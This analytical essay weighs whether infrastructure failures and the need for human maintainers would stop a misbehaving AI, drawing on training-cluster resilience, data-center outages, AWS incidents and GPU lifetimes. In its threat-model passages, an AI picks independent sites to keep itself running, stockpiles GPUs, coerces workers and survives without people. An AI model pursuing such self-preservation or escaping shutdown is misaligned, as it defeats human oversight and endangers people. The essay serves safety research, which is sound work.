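Meta's replicas still synchronize at the end of every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser design from Google, in which groups of chips called *learners* each train their own copy of the model at their own speed. A central *synchronizer* collects fragments of the model from the learners, combines them and sends back the result. In Google's experiments, it handled one of 24 fragments at each step.

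The synchronizer can proceed once it has received updates from a *minimum quorum* of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer to include slower learners, a period Google calls the *grace window*. Learners that have processed more data get more weight. A failed learner has a weight of zero until it returns, and after a long absence it copies the current state from another learner.

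The grace window is important. Google trained a small model with eight learners on two types of chip, one faster than the other. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the model averaged 37.6 on image tasks, but chips were idle 16% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the idle time disappeared, but the score fell to 25.7. Adding the window raised the score to 37.0 without any idle time.

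Google then simulated much larger systems in which each chip fails once a year. The table gives the effective training time. An "elastic" run can continue on fewer chips after a short pause. A run with one learner is ordinary synchronized training.

| Simulated chips | One learner, not elastic | One elastic learner | Four learners | Sixteen learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
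| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 89% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 73% | 86% |

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, so with 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. That is a much higher failure rate than in Meta's 2026 job, where a GPU averaged one interruption every 9.5 years. But the simulation also assumes a faster recovery, with the system adjusting to a loss in tens of seconds, whereas Meta needed minutes.

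Google trained real models using on the order of a thousand chips, removing and returning learners on the schedule that the simulation produced. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained under the failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tasks with eight learners and 69.7 with conventional elastic training. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so it is still uncertain whether the method works equally well for a frontier model.

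Both companies' systems still have shared parts. Meta's replicas rely on a common service to agree on which of them are healthy, and Google's learners rely on the synchronizer. Google runs the synchronizer on ordinary processors because it expects them to fail less often than AI chips. An operator could presumably also use the synchronizer to end the run.

### What still needs people

Over three months, ByteRobust identified 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones across all 778,135 language-model training jobs on ByteDance's platform. Explicit failures produced an error message or pointed to a particular machine, while implicit ones included hangs and unexplained slowdowns.

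One of those jobs trained a model on 9,600 GPUs for three months, and its effective training time reached 97%. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents in this run. ByteRobust handled 128 by removing a machine and restarting, 15 by removing a whole group of suspect machines, and 12 by going back to an earlier version of the training code. The other 20 were changes the engineers wanted to make. If such a change isn't urgent, ByteRobust waits up to a day for the next failure and makes the change during that restart.

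Restarting a run no longer depends on understanding what went wrong with it. After one hang, ByteRobust removed six machines and resumed training on standbys. While training continued, engineers tested the six for several days and found defective cores in two of them.

Other faults did hold up the work. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one communication hang by hand, and more than eight hours of testing to find the machines behind a case of silent corruption. Even with ByteRobust, runs that produced invalid numbers took 71 minutes on average to fix. Nvidia's own diagnostic tool caught only about 70% of silent corruption at ByteDance.

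Automation did much less well on the South Korean cluster. The software there could restart a failed job after about ten minutes and keep trying. Lablup found 12 series of such retries in 73 days of logs, and only four got training going again. Of 104 sessions that operators started by hand, 13 reached the training stage. Lablup describes the automatic success rate, 33%, as 2.7 times the manual rate of 12.5%, but this comparison counts each series of retries as a single attempt. The 12 series included 61 retries, so if one retry worked in each successful series, about 7% of retries succeeded.

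Three of the four successes came on the first retry, so retrying once is sensible. Retrying many times seems to achieve little, and one job failed 30 times in a row.

Most of the unsuccessful series had software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix. In another case the hardware was fine, but nobody had renewed the GPU licenses after a repair, so the servers couldn't rejoin the cluster and the retries failed for hours. Other servers worked but were slow, and operators kept them busy with small jobs so that the scheduler wouldn't choose them for the main run. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. It took staff from five organizations to diagnose a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers.

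Successful automatic recoveries had a median downtime of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual ones. Four cases are too few to establish much, but there is reason to expect a difference, because some manual recoveries took far longer when the failure came at night or on a weekend. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours.

ByteDance had custom monitoring, standby machines and a large engineering team. An operator who only switches on automatic retries shouldn't expect similar results.

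### Faster recovery in 2026

*Leto*, from October 2026, deals with failures that leave the hardware usable. When a training program crashes, the current state of the model normally disappears with it, even if the GPU is fine. Leto keeps that state in memory belonging to a separate program, and a second copy of the training program stands ready on the same GPU. After a crash, the second copy takes over from almost exactly where the first one stopped. Recovery took 6 to 19 seconds on clusters of up to 72 GPUs. On one of the test models, the best existing method took 88 seconds, including 53 spent repeating lost work.

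In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes, Leto kept effective training time above 95% when every failure left the hardware usable, compared with at most about 85% for existing methods. When no failure left the hardware usable, Leto did very slightly worse than the alternative. The gain would be modest at ByteDance, where a simple restart resolved fewer than a quarter of failures.

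*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matches the location of a checkpoint to the kind of failure. If only the program has crashed, the run recovers from the server's own memory. If the server is lost, the run uses a copy in a neighboring server, and if the whole rack is lost, it goes back to remote storage. On 16 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.9 times as fast as with existing systems after software failures, and 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast after rack failures.

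The neighboring server is in the same rack because copying within a rack is quicker. A power or cooling fault that disables the rack destroys both fast copies, but Han and colleagues consider rack failures rare enough to accept the risk.

### How far failures have become slowdowns

F1 is largely true of training runs on up to about 30,000 GPUs, at least at companies that have invested heavily in recovery. A single machine failure usually pauses these runs for minutes, and all the pauses together take up a few percent of the running time. At 100,000 GPUs, the evidence is one short test and some calculations. Even if Meta reaches 80%, the lost time equals leaving nearly 20,000 of its 98,000 GPUs idle.

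Protection also uses resources when a run is working normally. In the *FailBench* tests, keeping a spare copy of the model's state in another worker's memory slowed training by 3.7% to 176%, depending on how the job divided its work. Aljbab and Barrak found no method that was best in every case. Saving to disk slowed training by only 0.5% in one common design, but restoring from memory was faster. Saving only when a failure is about to happen avoids the regular slowdown, but does not protect against a crash that comes without warning.

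Most of these results concern one machine, or a few, failing at a time. ByteDance's four standbys for 1,024 machines illustrate the limits of F1. They are enough on 99% of occasions, but Wan and colleagues also consider a switch failure that takes out 32 machines at once. In that case, 28 replacements have to come through the slower route, and the run waits for them.

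## Power, cooling and network outages

A model can run on one server for months without a hardware fault, so failures of single GPUs and servers give little support to M2, the premise that failures would interrupt a misbehaving AI before it did serious harm. Outages across a whole building or region might support M2 better, since they can stop every copy of a model there, including those on standby machines. How much support they give depends on how often they happen and how often backup systems fail to cover them.

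### When grid power fails

Most grid disturbances are very short. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a July 2024 case in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A part failed on a transmission line in the eastern United States, and automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the line. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time.

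Even a dip that short can crash a computer, so data centers have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries that takes over at once. According to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by the AWS engineer Shalin Savalia, the switch takes a fraction of one cycle of the grid's alternating current. A full cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds.

If the grid voltage recovers within milliseconds, as it usually does, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers back to the grid. Otherwise, its batteries have to last only until the backup generators start. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

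Some data centers also count disturbances. Typically, after three disturbances within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. In the 2024 case, about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand left the grid, and about 1,260 megawatts stayed off for hours, mostly because of these counters.

Backup equipment can fail too. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked 129 people whose organizations had suffered a major power-related outage to name up to three common causes. Respondents most often named the uninterruptible power supply (39%), the switch that transfers the load from the grid (34%) and the generators (28%).

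Generators also need fuel. *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Airbus's data center in Madrid ran critically short of diesel during Spain's 2025 blackout because suppliers had more orders than they could handle. A blackout that lasts for days is therefore much harder for a data center to withstand than one that lasts an hour.

### The Virginia disconnection of July 2026

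The largest simultaneous test of data centers' backup power so far came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents findings from PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighboring states, and from Dominion, the local utility.

A conductor on a transmission line in northern Virginia pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The line's protection worked as designed and cut off the fault within two or three cycles. But several automatic attempts to reconnect the line followed, and within 24 seconds data centers drawing a total of 2,970 megawatts had switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which about a minute later caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect.

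PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of Dominion's preliminary figures for the two waves. That was 3.8% of the power PJM was supplying, and more than half the maximum demand of northern Virginia's two main data center clusters. The data centers were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

Failover seems to have kept nearly all of the computing running. Neither PJM nor Dominion reported lost work, and Savalia says that in this kind of transfer the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". AI workloads in these buildings probably continued, although nobody has published a count.

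The grid had no such protection. It suddenly had far more generation than demand, and PJM's operators needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits. According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centers were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. The Texas grid operator has identified at least 26 similar sudden disconnections of data centers or cryptocurrency miners since 2023, according to the Miami Herald.

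The July event is fairly strong evidence against relying on the grid to interrupt an AI. One loose conductor disturbed the supply to a large part of the world's densest group of data centers, and the computers apparently kept running. If a utility cut the power on purpose, the data centers would have the same batteries and generators to fall back on.

### When cooling fails

Losing cooling is in some ways worse than losing power. Batteries keep the chips running, but chips that run without cooling soon overheat.

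A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Take a rack that gives off 100 kilowatts of heat. Suppose that the coolant still circulates but can't release the heat outdoors, and that the rack has 200 liters of water to absorb it. Warming a liter of water by 1°C takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so a rise of 20°C takes:

**200 × 20 × 4.2 ÷ 100 = 168 seconds**

The 200 liters is an assumption, and a site with a large tank of chilled water would have longer. If the pumps stop as well, only the water inside their metal plates cools the chips, so they heat up sooner. GPUs slow down when they get too hot and eventually shut down to avoid damage.

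AWS had a cooling failure in northern Virginia in May 2026, as CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reported. Pingoru's copy of AWS's status updates, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), puts the first notice of trouble at 12:25 a.m. UTC on May 8. Twenty-eight minutes later, AWS reported that temperatures had risen in a single data center and that some hardware there had lost power. Some services were still affected the next morning.

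AWS advised customers to move to another *availability zone*, its term for one or more data centers designed to run independently of the others in a region. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* pointed out that this works less well for customers who haven't prepared for it.

Winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment at OpenAI's data center complex in Abilene, Texas, and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* also reported a multi-day outage and added that it damaged relations between OpenAI and the site's developer. Only two of the eight planned buildings were operating around that time, so it is uncertain how much AI work stopped. Still, this is the clearest recent case of an infrastructure failure that could have halted AI workloads for days.

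Such failures seem to be rare in training, since cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 2026 job.

### What operators report

The most widely used figures on outages come from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys the people who run them. In its 2025 survey, half of 754 respondents reported an "impactful" outage at their organization in the past three years. The share was 74% in 2020 and has fallen every year since, though only by two or three points in each of the last two surveys.

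"Impactful" is misleading here. Respondents rated their worst outage on a scale that began at "negligible", and 73% of those who had an outage chose negligible or minimal. Only 10% called it serious or severe, about 5% of all respondents.

The survey also asked for the main cause of the most recent impactful outage. On-site power problems were the most common answer, at 45%. No other cause, including cooling, accounted for more than 14%. But only 96 people answered this question, so the power figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the drop from 54% a year earlier could be due to chance.

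In a separate survey in early 2026, 92% of 220 respondents said that human error had contributed to their significant outages, though about a third of those called the contribution minor. The most common problem was staff failing to follow procedures. In late 2025, for example, a mistake during maintenance shut down a chiller, and the cooling failure disrupted the trading systems of the exchange operator CME for 11 hours.

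Staff sometimes cause outages as well as repair machines, and the margin argument tends to leave this out. If automation took over more of the maintenance, some of those outages would no longer happen, and M2 would become weaker.

All these answers depend on what respondents know and remember. The survey counts each organization once, whether it runs one site or fifty. Donnellan and colleagues also keep a database of publicly reported outages, but it overrepresents large, well-known services.

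The biggest gap is AI sites, which Uptime's analysis does not yet focus on because most are new and their designs vary a great deal. Donnellan and colleagues say that companies built some large training sites quickly, with designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining and relatively little protection against outages. More recent sites seem better protected. AI sites' heavy and variable power use might still make outages more common than at ordinary data centers, but nobody has good figures yet.

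Lawrence expects most builders of large AI sites to pay for backup, because the computers cost so much more than the power equipment. Applied Digital, a data center company, lost more than $60 million in production during a long outage in 2024 at a site without redundant power. Lawrence also thinks it is impossible, with current model designs, to protect a training run by spreading it over several sites, because the chips have to communicate too quickly. Google's looser training design, in which groups of chips don't wait for one another, may eventually change that. For now, an outage that takes out a building threatens a training run more than it threatens a service with copies elsewhere.

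### Why spare sites can fail together

Suppose a model runs at two sites, each down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both sites are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds.

If a shared cause, such as a faulty software update that both sites install, also disables both of them 0.01% of the time, it adds about 53 minutes of simultaneous downtime a year. That is roughly 100 times as much as independent failures that happen to overlap.

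| Number of sites | Time all are down per year, if independent | Time all are down per year, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 2 | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |
| 3 | 0.03 seconds | 53 minutes |

A third site hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. The same would be true of a tenth.

Common-cause failures are therefore the most likely kind of accident to stop an AI that runs in several places, but they must disable every copy to do so. Sites with different owners, software and power supplies share fewer causes of failure, and an AI acting to keep itself running could choose such sites.

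Shared causes of failure can be hard to see in advance. Savalia argues that data center companies copied the same electrical designs from campus to campus, so thousands of protective devices now react to a disturbance almost identically. Each device was set sensibly for its own building, but nobody coordinated the settings across the region.

### AWS in Virginia, October 2025

Redundant parts of a system can also disrupt one another. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and lasted about 14 and a half hours.

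DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's system for translating names into numerical addresses. AWS runs three copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's list of addresses, each in a different availability zone, so that updates continue if one copy is lost.

One of the three copies of the program was running unusually slowly that night. It checked that its list of DynamoDB's addresses was the newest, but before it wrote the list, a second copy put a newer one in place. The slow copy then replaced the newer list with its old one. Meanwhile, the second copy was clearing out old lists and deleted the one now in use. This left DynamoDB without any addresses, and the software could not repair the damage. This particular accident could not have happened with only one copy of the program.

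Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers then had so many servers to reconnect that their requests timed out before it could process them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but customers could not launch new virtual machines normally until the following afternoon.

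Automatic failover made the outage worse. AWS's health checks tested new machines before their network connections were ready, marked them unhealthy, and took working capacity out of service. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. Failover did help customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions. They could still use those copies, although the copies lagged behind the originals.

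Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. AWS did not report on AI workloads separately, but a model on one of these machines could have kept running if it didn't need the affected services. At the crash rate in the Nvidia cluster described earlier, about one in six copies of a model would have crashed during those 14 and a half hours. Most of those could have restarted without launching new machines.

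Some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management console for the first hour and a half of the outage. Physical servers gradually lost contact with the system that manages them, and AWS couldn't process further changes to the state of their virtual machines until contact resumed. AWS had reconnected all the servers by 5:28 a.m. A customer who wanted to shut down a misbehaving AI that night might have found the usual controls unavailable while the AI kept running, in which case the outage would have worked against M2.

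### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf, March 2026

Physical destruction is much harder to recover from. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, 2026, objects struck a data center in one of AWS's three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Oladimeji (2026), in *AWS UAE hit by AZ Outage after Objects Strike Data Center*, quotes AWS as saying that the fire department had shut off both the power to the building and its generators. AWS was waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

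By the next morning, a second zone had a power failure, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

AWS first expected to restore connectivity within several hours. Six and a half months later, it announced that it could not recover data held only in the first zone or only in Bahrain. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

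The damage in Bahrain extended across more than one zone and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Customers who kept copies in several zones still needed one in another region.

Any AI workload in the burning building must have stopped when the fire department cut the power, if not before. AWS has not said how many there were. The outage resembled a halt in that people cut the power deliberately and decided when it could come back. But they did so to fight a fire, and the order applied to only one building. Someone with a copy of the same model elsewhere would have lost only the use of the machines in that building.

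Finding new machines may be harder for an AI than for an ordinary website. The chief executive of an AWS partner company told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for AI is. Lawrence expects the cost of the hardware to make it hard to keep spare capacity at several sites. A regional disaster could therefore, for some time, reduce the number of copies an AI can run. This gives M2 some support for an AI that needs a lot of hardware, but very little for one that fits on a single server.

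### Power swings that damage the equipment

AI may also make its own infrastructure less reliable. The GPUs in a training run calculate and pause in step, so their power demand rises and falls together. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen people in the power and data center industries for *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, and almost all of them described physical stress on the equipment.

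Some operators installed batteries to smooth out power swings and had to replace them within months or even weeks. Cranks broke off in small gas engines. One person said gas turbines cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which then added batteries to reduce the strain. Turbines also cracked at smaller data centers in Britain.

An unnamed person involved in financing data centers told Malik that some were running only about 80% of the time, which would mean 73 days of downtime a year. Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability from a planned campus in West Texas, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. If the 80% figure is right, outages at some AI sites are common enough to interrupt a long training run repeatedly. But the figure comes from one person, who didn't say which sites were affected or whether they went down completely.

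The problem may not last. Besides using batteries, operators can run pointless calculations during the pauses to keep power use steady, although this wastes electricity. Nvidia is also working with power specialists to reduce the swings. The developer of the Texas campus delayed its first power delivery from 2027 to 2028, partly to allow more time for engineering. The swings also occur mainly during training. Inference requests don't all start and stop together, so an AI that only needed to run, without further training, might put much less strain on its power supply.

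### Would an outage come at the right time?

Uptime's survey gives a rough idea of how likely an outage is to begin while an AI is misbehaving. If half of operators have an outage in three years, and outages arrive at a constant rate, the average operator has one about every 4.3 years. The chance of one starting in a given week is about 1 in 230, or about 1 in 3,000 for a serious or severe outage. The chance for a single site should be lower, since many operators have several sites.

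An outage also has to last long enough to matter. Of the outages that Uptime collected from public reports, 55% ended within 12 hours. Average downtime per year doesn't show how long each outage lasts. The 53 minutes a year in the example of two sites might be one outage of nearly nine hours every ten years.

Nobody chooses when an outage happens, so it is as likely to hit an AI doing useful work as one attacking a power company. It might also disable the monitoring people rely on to notice the attack, or the controls they would use to end it, as the AWS outage could have done.

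Once an outage begins, nearly everyone involved tries to end it. AWS's engineers started work immediately in October 2025, and customers in the Gulf moved their operations to other regions. Malik reports estimates of lost revenue ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars per minute of downtime. Anyone who wanted an AI to stay off after an outage would have to know about the problem before the power came back and persuade the operator to leave the machines idle.

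## How long an AI system could run without human repair

M3, the last premise of the margin argument, is that recovery needs people and that those people could refuse. How soon a refusal would matter depends on which work they stopped doing. If nobody ran the grid, most data centers would probably shut down within days, but many of the chips inside them could last for years.

### Why killing everyone might doom the AI too

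AI Impacts starts from a scenario of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The group's argument that an AI would doom itself by such an attack has five premises:

1. An AI needs electricity and working chips.
2. People run the power plants, replace the parts that break and manufacture the replacements.
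3. An AI could not be confident of doing all this itself without trying it first.
4. People would notice it trying.
5. An AI with long-term goals would not gamble with its own survival.

The first two are plainly true today. On the third, AI Impacts points out that most people have hands capable of any manual job and still have to learn each one, so even an AI with excellent robots would need practice. A commenter objected that the post overstates the difficulty because it leaves out how an AI trying to solve the problem would go about it. Stockpiling spare GPUs, for example, wouldn't make an AI self-sufficient, but it would give the AI more years to learn.

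The fourth premise looks weaker, because it assumes that practice would seem suspicious. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. An AI could then practice openly, with its owners' approval, and people would not take the robots as a warning.

An AI might also persuade or coerce skilled workers into helping until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts replies that this would be harder than winning over a small, selected group, because these workers live all over the world.

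On the fifth premise, AI Impacts accepts that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. But an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone.

According to The Sociable's summary, RAND's 2025 report on extinction risk lists surviving without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to cause extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would be in no hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. If so, the need for maintainers might delay extinction without preventing the loss of control.

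### What would stop first

If everyone stopped work at once, the lack of grid operators would probably have the first noticeable effect, because they constantly deal with faults and imbalances like the one in Virginia in July 2026. Nobody has tested how long a large grid would run unattended. Guesses in online debates range from days to a few weeks.

Backup generators would then last as long as their fuel, and Airbus's Madrid site ran short in 2025 even with suppliers still at work.

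The lifespan of the cooling system is harder to estimate. Chips overheat within minutes if cooling fails, but it may not fail for a long time. Microsoft ran a sealed data center on the seabed for two years without anyone going inside to service it. Most sites on land rely on people to change filters, service pumps and maintain the water supply, so they might not run as long.

A cluster with power and cooling would still need occasional restarts. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of records from Delta, a system with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. Delta had eight system-wide outages, about one every 107 days, and GPU errors caused none of them. Network problems caused three, file system errors caused two, two were for maintenance, and one was caused by a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

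GPU errors took individual servers out of use. In one case, staff needed 23 hours to clear a server of jobs and reboot it. In another, a memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring alerted anyone to reset the GPU. An AI with administrator access could probably order resets and reboots without staff, but it would need a robot or a person to replace a faulty card.

| What people do | How soon the system would suffer without it |
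|---|---|
| Run the grid | Hours to days |
| Deliver generator fuel | Hours to days after grid power fails |
| Maintain the cooling | Minutes after a breakdown, which might not happen for years |
| Restart networks and storage | A few months, if Delta is typical |
| Replace broken servers | Days for a large synchronized job, months or years for a small one |
| Make new chips | Years |

AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years, but this figure covers only how long the chips would last. An AI that lost grid power would need its own power supply long before it needed a factory to make replacement chips.

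### How long the chips would last

Suppose that a fixed share *f* of the working GPUs fails for good each year and nobody replaces them. The share still working after *t* years is (1 − f)<sup>t</sup>, so half remain after:

**t = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − f)**

This gives about 13.5 years if 5% fail each year, and 6.6 years if 10% do.

These rates are assumptions, but the records of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provide a rough check. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had a serious memory error and 1,127 lost contact with the rest of their server, a total of 4,220 failures. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* puts the combined running time of all Titan's GPUs, including those installed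 later, at over 100,000 years. Few of the later GPUs failed, so dividing the 4,220 failures by this running time gives an average failure rate of roughly 4% a year.

The true rate of permanent failure could be lower, because Min and colleagues say only that these two kinds of failure often led to replacement, so some of the 4,220 GPUs may have remained usable. It could also be higher, because staff removed many GPUs before they failed, expecting them to fail soon.

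Titan's failure rate also changed greatly over time, which the average does not show. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the machine at first had about one failure a week. Failures began to increase in the second half of 2015, after more than two years of operation, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 servers a day, each with one GPU. At that rate, it would have lost about 21% of its GPUs in a year without replacements. A prediction based on Titan's first two years would have greatly overestimated how long it could run without repair.

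The cause was a manufacturing defect on the circuit card that held the GPU. Staff could not easily repair the card, and Nvidia no longer made that model. Nvidia found or made more of the GPUs, and Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 by July 2017. But even with a full staff and the manufacturer's help, the national laboratory could not replace them all.

The Llama 3 training run gives a rough upper limit on the permanent failure rate of newer GPUs. Faults in its GPUs and their memory occurred at a rate equal to about 11% of the GPUs per year, but some of those GPUs would have worked again after a reset. The assumed rates of 5% and 10% therefore look reasonable.

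A fault that is minor today may become permanent when nobody can fix it. A server with a dead power supply is useless until someone replaces the part, even if all its GPUs are healthy. At the failure rate of 2–5% a month that IBM saw, half the machines would be gone after 14 to 34 months if each failure permanently removed one machine.

A model that needs several GPUs at once would also lose computing power faster than the number of working GPUs falls. If a model needs all eight GPUs of one server, the chance that all eight survive for *t* years is (1 − f)<sup>8t</sup>, so the number of intact servers halves eight times as fast as the number of working GPUs.

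| GPUs lost for good each year | Half the GPUs remain after | Half the servers still have all eight GPUs after |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (roughly Titan's average) | 17 years | 2.1 years |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 10 months |
| 21% (Titan's peak) | 3 years | 4 months |

If 1,000 servers had eight GPUs each and 5% of the working GPUs failed each year, half the GPUs would still work after 13.5 years, but only about four servers would have all eight working. A technician could assemble many more complete servers by moving working GPUs between machines. Software might also spread the model over several damaged servers, though the model would run more slowly.

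Four servers could still run four copies of the AI. Without repairs, an AI would lose most of its computing power long before it lost its last copy, assuming that power, cooling and the other parts kept working.

### Data centers without technicians

Microsoft's underwater experiment, Project Natick, is the best-documented test of running servers without repair. In spring 2018 the company lowered a steel cylinder containing 864 servers and filled with dry nitrogen 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. No one could get inside to fix anything. When Microsoft raised the cylinder in 2020, it reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of servers on land.

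BGR's *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* reports six failures among 855 servers underwater and eight among 135 in the comparison group on land. These failure rates, 0.7% and 5.9%, fit Microsoft's ratio. But with so few failures, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24.

Microsoft suspected two main reasons for the low failure rate. Nitrogen corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and no one was in the cylinder to bump into the hardware. If the second explanation is right, M3 overstates how much an AI would lose without technicians.

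The experiment lasted only two years, which was too short to show how servers age. Titan's GPUs were still reliable at that age. A modern AI rack also gives off far more heat than an ordinary one, and heat was the main contributor to the failures on Titan. The servers also still relied on people, since Microsoft's team operated them remotely and others kept the islands' grid and communications working.

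For future sites, Microsoft considered a "lights-out" design, in which operators would switch off the few servers that failed early and replace the whole set about every five years. This design uses spare capacity instead of repair, but it still needs a factory to produce the next set.

Microsoft has since shelved underwater data centers, according to MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers*, but Chinese companies have continued. Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025) reported that the operator of a site off Hainan claimed no servers had failed and no on-site maintenance had been needed since its launch. That claim is hard to compare with Microsoft's results without knowing how many servers the site has and how old they are.

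A second Chinese site, off Shanghai, began operating in May 2026, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). TechRadar's *China unveils world's first underwater data center* says it holds nearly 2,000 servers, some with GPUs. The site should eventually provide better evidence about AI hardware than Natick did. Repairs at such sites may require lifting a whole module to the surface, so operators have a strong incentive to avoid them.

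On land, companies are trying to give some of the technicians' work to robots. Meta is testing robots that change network cables, restart servers, push loose hardware back into place and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). These robots are slower than technicians, and people supervise them. Microsoft has shown one robot arm moving cables aside while another plugs in a transceiver, the small part that connects a cable to a network port. A server rack from the Japanese company SoftBank has no cables, so that robots can replace faulty units more easily, according to Robotics and Automation News.

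All of these projects still depend on people to supply power, parts and robots, but they could greatly reduce the number of people who ever go near a particular server.

### Could an AI live on what people left behind?

Participants in an online forum disagreed about whether an AI would last for weeks, months or decades without human industry. One imagined that everyone had died, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots could repair each other and collect more chips and panels from houses and data centers. This participant argued that solar cells work for about 30 years and that GPUs might last for decades if the AI kept them clean and cool.

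The AI would then have plenty of time to learn to make chips. It could also use simpler methods than today's industry does, such as electron-beam lithography, which draws very fine circuits with equipment that is much easier to build than the most advanced chip-making machines. This method is too slow to be profitable, but an AI with no competitors could compensate by building enormous numbers of electron-beam machines.

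The other participant, a skeptic, expected the robots and chips to stop working within weeks or months, mainly because power stations would fail. The skeptic thought the grid might collapse within days, leaving the AI without the electricity it needed to build anything. After the first participant pointed out that the solar panel did not need a grid, the skeptic agreed that an AI with the panel could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

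They still disagreed about how much computing power the AI would need. The skeptic expected the first dangerous systems to need far more than one chip, and current hardware supports that view. A server with eight GPUs draws about 11 kilowatts, based on the power use of a standard Nvidia rack. If a household solar panel averages 70 watts over day and night, running one server continuously would take about 160 panels, plus batteries. Robots would have to collect, connect and maintain all of these. This would be much harder than starting with one chip, although a capable AI with good robots might manage it.

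Titan's record gives some support to each side. Its GPUs lasted longer in cooler positions, so an AI that ran its chips cooler might extend their lives considerably. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, also found lower survival in the top section of each cabinet than in the bottom. But Titan's defect affected thousands of cards of the same model at a similar age, and a large store of scavenged GPUs could share a weakness too.

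How long an AI could run also depends on what it has arranged beforehand. An AI with robots, solar panels and spare parts already in place might last for decades, but one running in an ordinary data center without robots would probably stop when the power failed.

### When AI might need nobody

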